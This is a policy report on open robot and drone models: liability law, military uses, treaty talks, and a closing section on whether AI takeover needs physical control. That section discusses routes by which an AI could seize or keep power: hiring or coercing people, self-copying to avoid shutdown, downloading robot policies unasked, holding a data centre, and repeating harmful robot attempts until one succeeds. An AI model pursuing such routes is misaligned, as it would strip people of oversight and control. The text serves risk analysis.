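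American courts have not agreed on whether software alone is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim over a risk-scoring algorithm used in New Jersey bail decisions, partly because its maker had not distributed it commercially. That reasoning would help the developer of a free model. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims that concerned the design of a chatbot app, but not the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the model technology behind the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided these claims.

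Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people injured by them sue the developers. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Injury claims so far

The best-documented claims over learned controllers involve cars. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had looked away to find a dropped phone, so a user's carelessness does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

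The closest case involving humanoids is an employment dispute. Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

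### Who would probably pay for the scald

Britain and China have clear rules for the robot itself. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, producers and importers are strictly liable for defective goods, including components, but it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as goods. China's Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either the producer or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other was responsible for the defect.

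| System | Who probably pays the customer | The model developers | Main untested point |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The robot company, or also its importer if it is based outside the EU | Universities probably exempt; companies might share the bill | Whether a company's free release is commercial, and whether weights are software |
| United States | The robot company | Probably nothing, unless they helped to build the robot | Whether published weights are a product |
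| Britain | The robot company or its importer | Probably nothing under the 1987 Act | Whether software alone counts as goods |
| China | The robot company or the shop | Unclear | Whether weights count as a product |

Whether the model developers are liable matters most when the robot company cannot pay, as may happen with a start-up. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require it. A shop has to pay only if nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU, so it is not liable just because a known manufacturer is bankrupt. If the robot was made in the EU, the only solvent business left to sue might be the one that published a model the robot was built on.

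## Open models on drones and platforms that can carry weapons

Liability law mostly deals with accidents, but some drones and military vehicles are built to cause harm. Researchers have adapted several open models to fly drones, and the best-tested one reaches its goal in about half of its real flights. Armed forces also use open language models, but the known uses are mostly in planning and analysis. Much of the autonomy in current wars comes from small, specialised vision software.

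### Open models as drone pilots

In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) started from the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-VL and added a small action expert, much as π0 does. They trained the model on simulated flights and questions about aerial images, with no recordings of real flights.

In real-world tests, the model ran on a computer aboard a DJI M30T, a commercial four-rotor drone. An operator entered an instruction naming one or two landmarks, and the drone had to visit them in order and stop near the last one. It succeeded in 48 of 100 flights. The training data included 3D reconstructions of two of the four test sites. In simulation, the model succeeded 62.9% of the time in environments it had trained on and 52.7% in new ones. DualVLN, an earlier open navigation model, succeeded 38.9% and 36.7% of the time, respectively.

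Many of the failures came at the end of the flight. In one simulated experiment, the drone entered the goal area in 68.4% of flights but stopped there in only 57.1%.

Models built for robot arms can also learn to fly drones. *Exp2VLA* (2026) retrained π0.5, which contains Google's PaliGemma, to fly to coloured shapes on request. The retrained model succeeded 62.6% to 68.0% of the time on combinations of shape and colour from its training, and 51.7% of the time on new combinations. The much smaller SmolVLA reached 46.6% in a scene with a single object.

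A language model can also direct a drone without controlling its flight in detail. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, gave ten models a camera image and four choices: fly toward a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that the drone has arrived. Ordinary software carried out each choice. The table shows the five models they tested both in simulation and on a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone.

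| Model | Weights | Simulated success (160 runs) | Real success (20 flights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 64.4% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 46.2% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 21.2% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | Open | 0% | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned by Park and colleagues | Open starting model | 31.2% | 55% |

The small open models often reached the target but never declared arrival, so those attempts counted as failures. Fine-tuning on generated drone data fixed most of this for NVIDIA's model, Cosmos3-Edge-2B. In real flight, the fine-tuned model had two more successes than Gemini out of 20, which is too small a lead to show that it flies better overall. The evidence is stronger for moving targets, such as a toy plane pulled across the floor, where it succeeded in 5 of 10 flights and Gemini in none. This is probably because Gemini took 3.5 seconds to choose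 each action in simulation, while the small model took 0.6.

As with robot arms, scores depend heavily on the test. *WorldVLN* (2026) reports about 79% success for its world-action model on short tasks such as approaching an object or landing. On the 521-episode test in *Fly as Instructed* (2026), which also checks whether the drone follows its instructions in order, the same model stopped in the right place only 31.5% of the time. *Fly as Instructed* introduces a newer model that did so 77.0% of the time but collided with something in about one flight in eight.

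### Why flying differs from moving an arm

A drone has to lift its computer and power it from the same battery that keeps it in the air, whereas a tabletop arm can use a computer of any weight, plugged into the wall. None of the four open navigation models that Liu and colleagues used for comparison could run on the drone's computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, so they tested those models only in simulation.

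The alternative is to run the model on the ground, which adds delay and depends on a radio link. In *AeroAct* (2026), a real drone flew to a yellow foam mat in a laboratory while a server computed its movements, with a delay of about 0.8 seconds. That delay is tolerable indoors at low speed, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 8 metres before it reacted to anything new. A four-rotor drone can hover while it waits, which uses time and battery, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving.

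A robot arm's cameras view objects within about a metre, while a drone may have to recognise a building 180 metres away, from an angle that few photographs on the web show. OpenFlyV2's distance estimates from aerial images were off by 47 metres on average, a slightly smaller error than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, navigation methods developed for indoor robots transfer poorly to drones.

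Flying a drone requires less precision than handling objects. Liu and colleagues counted a simulated flight as successful if the drone stopped within 25 metres of the goal, whereas an arm that misses a cup by two centimetres has failed. The learned model also has less to do, because it only chooses points to fly to, and a conventional flight controller keeps the drone level and flies it there. This division of work is one reason a model with a billion parameters can fly a drone passably.

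### What armed forces do with open models

**Russia.** The fullest public account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt released large models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, into applications for government and military use rather than trying to train their own from scratch. By contrast, it attributes the autonomy on Russian drones to narrow machine-learning functions built into the aircraft, and describes the result as "not comprehensive autonomy but functional independence at the tactical edge."

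CSIS is sceptical of much of what Russian manufacturers advertise. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded any. The V2U drone is the exception. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found onboard computers but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, with civilian casualties. The study is based on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, so it can't establish what software every drone runs.

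In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at 50 km/h on combat-support tasks and was "powered by DeepSeek", according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The article carries a Reuters investigation based on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Taiwan News (2025) relayed that about a dozen tenders from organisations linked to the Chinese military mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, and The Decoder notes that Alibaba's Qwen also appears in the records.

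The uses in these records fall into two groups, planning and target tracking. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The second group consists of two dozen tenders and patents, reported in Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, for drones that recognise and track targets, a task that does not need a language model. A tender also describes what a military wants, which may differ from what it has. According to The Jerusalem Post's copy of the report, how the weapons work and how widely China has deployed them are state secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek steers the P60 or only interprets its orders.

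Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that US military AI consists mostly of narrow programs that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. US drones are becoming more autonomous but still need a lot of involvement from pilots.

In a demonstration by the American company Scout AI, a language model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion parameters aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. One of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. TechSpot reports that the system did this without real-time human intervention. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* adds that the software submits its plan for approval before carrying it out, so a person may still have authorised the mission. The large model writes instructions and does not change the vehicles' own flight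 or driving software. A staged demonstration against one parked truck gives little idea of how such a system would perform in combat.

The war in Ukraine is the most heavily documented drone war. Autonomy there is partial, and human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage targets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

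### How much a language backbone adds

A vision network trained for one job, such as recognising a known type of object, can be small and fast enough for a cheap drone. A model such as OpenFlyV2 would add weight, cost and delay for the ability to understand sentences, which this job does not require. Most of the battlefield autonomy in these accounts is of this narrow kind, so the release of language models has probably contributed little to it so far.

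Language models are more useful when the task changes from one mission to the next or involves several machines. The older planning system UAV-VLA, which works from satellite images, produced flight plans 6.5 times as fast as human operators at comparable quality, according to the *Unmanned Aerial Robotics* review. Park and colleagues had four simulated drones find and read signs. Every off-the-shelf model did better as a commander, writing orders for four separate pilot models, than when it flew all four drones itself. The open Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 26.7% to 53.3%. The fine-tuned Cosmos model, the most successful pilot in real flight, succeeded as a commander in 3.3% of attempts. Every commander directed copies of a closed Google model, so these figures don't describe a fully open system.

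In *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, judges that general-purpose models are still too slow and unreliable to match human drone operators. Large models need a data link that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to carry are less capable. This could change as small models improve. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before a model as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, and it cautions that a model that fits may still not work in combat.

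### Proposals for what should follow

**Limits on open release.** The Russian case is the clearest argument for publishing fewer models, because a country that does not compete at the frontier can build on model weights that others have released. Licences that ban military use, such as Llama 2's, are unlikely to stop an army.

New limits on open models would not affect those Russia already has. Two of the four model families that CSIS names are Chinese, so American or European rules would not apply to much of the supply. A rule aimed at the most powerful models would also not cover the backbone of OpenFlyV2, which has under a billion parameters. GovAI worries instead that the US military may have to choose between Chinese models and weaker American ones, because the best open-weight models come from China and American companies keep their best models closed and guarded. It suggests that American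 developers consider giving vetted defence firms access with fewer safeguards, but acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up autonomous drones.

**Controls on hardware.** Chips are easier to count than model downloads, and their supply is concentrated. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American firms made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. But these parts reached Russia despite sanctions and export controls, and most are ordinary commercial electronics. GovAI reports that China and Russia also use NVIDIA's Jetson computers, the most common choice for on-board autonomy, and that rival products are available. Stricter controls would probably make military drones more expensive without stopping production, and would burden civilian projects that use the same computers.

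A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict what a weapon does regardless of the model inside it, so it would cover weapons that use small vision systems, which limits on language models miss. Governments have discussed such a treaty for years under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew during 2026. By September more than 70 states had accepted a draft text from the convention's expert group as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In October 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Secretary-General António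 Guterres asked the November review conference in Geneva for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, Russia objected on the final night to the word "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other states gave up both. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief,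 Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Any one country can still block binding rules in this forum, so Løvold concludes that supporters must pursue them elsewhere. A treaty they negotiated on their own could be stronger, but Russia and the United States, which are among the leading developers of these weapons, would probably not join.

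In *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025), Goncharuk argues that the United States and its allies should move quickly to weapons that perceive, decide and act on their own, because Russia and China are already building them. The case for speed is strongest where an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, but it is weaker as an argument against testing. Steckler warns that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, or carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines, could endanger soldiers and discourage the military from adopting AI. He wants minimum requirements for new systems and meaningful human authority over the use of force. The United States could adopt both without waiting for a treaty.

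## Arguments about AI takeover and the need for physical control

Armies choose to put software in charge of their drones, but some researchers worry that AI systems could take power from people and keep it without anyone choosing this. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the outcome as the permanent disempowerment of more or less all humans, whether by one AI system or many, and puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

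A common reply is that software cannot conquer a world it cannot touch. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Taking power over people, and holding it, requires acting in the physical world.
2. AI systems have no bodies.
3. They therefore depend on people to act for them.
4. People can refuse.

### Who relies on the argument

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, defends a version of the argument that AI would need physical control to take over. His article in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee expects AI to improve quickly, but he doubts that a superhuman system would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone, because it would start with far fewer material resources than governments and large companies. He points out that the leaders who controlled resources, rather than the physicists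 and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War, ended up running their countries. The example is weaker than it looks because most of those scientists were not trying to take power.

Lee also argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex to predict by thought alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to design new life forms within about a week, which would let it do without robots and people. Lee thinks the AI would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

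In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, describes what an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. Among other things, it would have to control key physical systems, persuade people to help, and keep operating without human support.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect transformative effects to take decades and control to stay mainly with people and organisations. Their argument depends largely on how slowly the world adopts new technology, so a good, publicly downloadable robot policy would not refute it.

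### Why critics think it was never strong

*Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of ways an AI could affect the world without a body, argues that a human dictator also relies on other people to carry out orders, so if an AI could not change the world without a body, a dictator could not change it either.

Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to obtain human labour. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds an example based on a glove from robotics research that records touch and hand position. A rogue AI might pay people to wear such gloves so that it could direct them while they work. Relying on people to refuse is a weak safeguard, because they may not know whom they are working for and the AI needs only those who accept.

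Other critics dispute the claim that AI systems lack physical means. Carlsmith expects automated factories, vehicles, weapons and power grids to be easier for an AI to control than anything that needs human workers, and he singles out general-purpose robots as especially useful. He doesn't treat success as automatic, because an AI would have to hack past the defences of the time, and building things is slow and tends to be noticed.

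An AI also may not need to do anything physical to disempower people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. AI systems could dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. The last could happen while people still did all the manual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss through over-reliance on them. It notes that experts disagree about which capabilities the active kind would require.

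These replies show that an AI could gain power without robots. They are less convincing about how it would keep that power, since its human workers could learn the purpose of their work and stop. Several writers therefore treat human labour as a stage on the way to robots. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, co-author of the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, imagines superintelligent systems controlling today's best robots, perhaps after coaching unskilled workers by phone. Davidson and MacAskill describe a similar order for rapid industrial growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI-directed human labour comes first, then machines that can reproduce themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision.

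### What open robot models change

Open robot models don't change what it takes to hold power, so they don't affect the first step of the argument. They do weaken the claim that AI systems have no bodies. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model, can direct a simulated arm through most of a tabletop benchmark with its published weights unchanged. But an AI system still has to get access to a robot, and most robots belong to someone who can switch them off.

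Controlling a robot arm reduces an AI agent's dependence on people only for the movements themselves. The agent can pick up a cup without a person, but it still needs people to install the arm, power it and replace its worn parts.

An AI that uses a robot instead of a worker avoids a possible objection as well as a wage. A technician told to put a pressurised can on a burner may object, but robot policies mostly don't, and language models refuse far less often when they control a robot arm than they do in chat.

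### One act, one site, or a whole economy

"Physical control" covers three very different needs. The figures in the first two rows below are rough estimates.

| Need | Skill | Reliability | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single harmful act | One short movement, such as placing or pushing | Low, if failed attempts go unnoticed | One |
| Control of a site | Every essential job there, including repairs | Near-perfect on each job, for weeks | Tens |
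| An economy without people | Mining, chipmaking, power, building and repairing robots | Enough for machines to be built faster than they fail | Millions |

Open policies can already carry out a single harmful act in staged conditions. π0 succeeded in 39.6% of its harmful HazardArena attempts on a real arm. Low reliability gives limited protection because one success is enough to cause harm. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 39.6%, three attempts give a 78% chance. Even at 12.8%, the best score on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks in August 2026, ten attempts give a 75% chance.

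These figures assume that nobody intervenes and that a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged, although a dropped can, for example, may roll out of reach. The robot can also harm only what is near it, and anything more ambitious would probably take many precise steps, which open policies usually fail to complete. A single harmful act might kill someone, but it would not give an AI system power over a country.

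An AI that expected people to try to shut it down might want to control a building where its computers could keep running. Suppose a small data centre needs 100 physical jobs a day. At a 90% success rate, ten would fail. If failures were independent, retrying each failed job once would leave one failure a day, and retrying a second time would leave one every ten days.

In practice, failures cluster by task, as LingBot-VLA's did, and retrying doesn't help with a job the robot can't do at all. The site would stop running at the first essential job the robot couldn't do. Even the best policies can't reliably do most of the benchmark tasks that Playground tracks, and those are mostly far simpler than replacing a power supply.

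The number of robots is a smaller obstacle than the building's dependence on outside electricity, spare parts and network connections, which people can cut. At the $60,000 quoted for a programmable Unitree humanoid, 30 would cost $1.8 million, although they could not lift a typical server.

If people depended on an AI, it might keep a site running without robots. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can still have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but hesitate because it has no workable alternative. Tested fallbacks would protect against this better than limits on robot models.

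In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that, with their chips, power and robots, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain power plants and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build data centres.

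Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself too. She also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while people still did key physical jobs. A shortage of robots is therefore a better argument against extinction than against takeover, and it only works against extinction if the AI is trying to survive.

AI is still very far from self-sufficiency. Another post in Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring the distance by how much a sector's output would fall if all the people left. In every major sector, output would still fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, don't farm by themselves. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 20 million, automating 99% of the work would still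 leave 200,000 people, and getting down to 2,000 would require automating 99.99%.

Lee expects progress to stall in that last stretch. He thinks specialised machines will do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people will do the rest, and that these people will have to be on site. For example, a worker in Taiwan can't clear a fault at a mine in Chile.

Robot lifetimes matter as much as robot production. To keep N robots working when each lasts L years, factories must build N/L robots a year. Take ten million robots as an illustration:

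- If each lasts five years, factories must build two million a year, about 33 times the humanoid shipments projected for 2026. Five annual doublings would nearly get there.
- If each lasts one week, they must build 520 million a year.

Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so the five-year case is not absurd if judged only by shipments. Lee questions the robots' durability. A human body can work for decades, while he expects a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week to be uneconomic.

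Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. Apple's trials support her view for tabletop work, since the same type of arm performed much better with a better controller. But the trials don't test durability, and tabletop tasks involve few of the demands Lee has in mind, such as climbing telephone poles or working in crawl spaces.

The two also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on that know-how, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

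Current robot results fit Lee's forecast better, but they are weak evidence about 2036 because the share of benchmark tasks that robots do reliably has more than doubled since August 2025.

### What openness adds

Closed models can also control robots, and in Apple's tests the best ones outperformed every open model. Publishing the weights still matters, partly because an AI agent with internet access and a rented GPU could download a robot policy without asking anyone. To use a closed policy, it would need an account with the provider or a way to steal the weights.

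Open VLA policies may help a very capable agent only modestly. The strongest language models already do worse when given ready-made grasping routines, so they might have little use for a downloaded policy that fails most unfamiliar tasks. A well-integrated VLA could still make the robot faster and somewhat more reliable. Open policies would help a weaker agent more, but such an agent is also less likely to manage the rest of a takeover.

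Second, no provider can switch off a downloaded model. Google could cut off a user of Gemini Robotics-ER, which runs on its servers. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a shutdown works when people can spot the danger in time, locate its parts, and stop them without causing greater harm. Copies on unknown computers are hard to locate, and Carlsmith gives self-copying AI as an example of a failure that would be hard to reverse.

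Robots are much easier to find than copies of a file. They stay in one place or need recharging, and someone can unplug them. Once a model's weights are released, stopping the robots that run it is therefore easier than withdrawing the model. The difference would shrink if robots became so common that a few more went unnoticed.

Open models also help defenders. Researchers were able to measure how robot policies respond to harmful instructions because they could download, retrain and look inside the models. Lee argues that people facing a rogue AI could make other copies of leading models and use them for defence. Published weights let people do this without a developer's permission, although the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

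A RAND paper on combining advanced robotics with AI found no straightforward regulation that would limit dangerous combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation.

### The step most likely to give way

If progress continues, the claim that AI systems depend on people will probably change the most. Robot models have already weakened the claim that AI systems have no bodies, but a robot arm gives an AI little independence while people must supply its power and parts. The number of people required could fall a long way, which would make refusal to cooperate less effective. When a system needs tens of millions of people to cooperate, a small fraction can stop it by refusing. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra notes, an AI could rely on people it had coerced or who were willing to help.

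Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain that produces AI, from mines to data centres, count the people it needs, and repeat the count as automation spreads. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. If robots improved quickly but few humanoids were sold, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

Better evidence that AI could run physical infrastructure without people would be a power plant or chip factory that ran for months with nobody on site, while robots made the repairs, including repairs to one another. Benchmark scores will not settle the question, because somebody resets the objects and repairs the arm between attempts. A factory with automated production would still depend on people if it needed a night crew to fix the machines.
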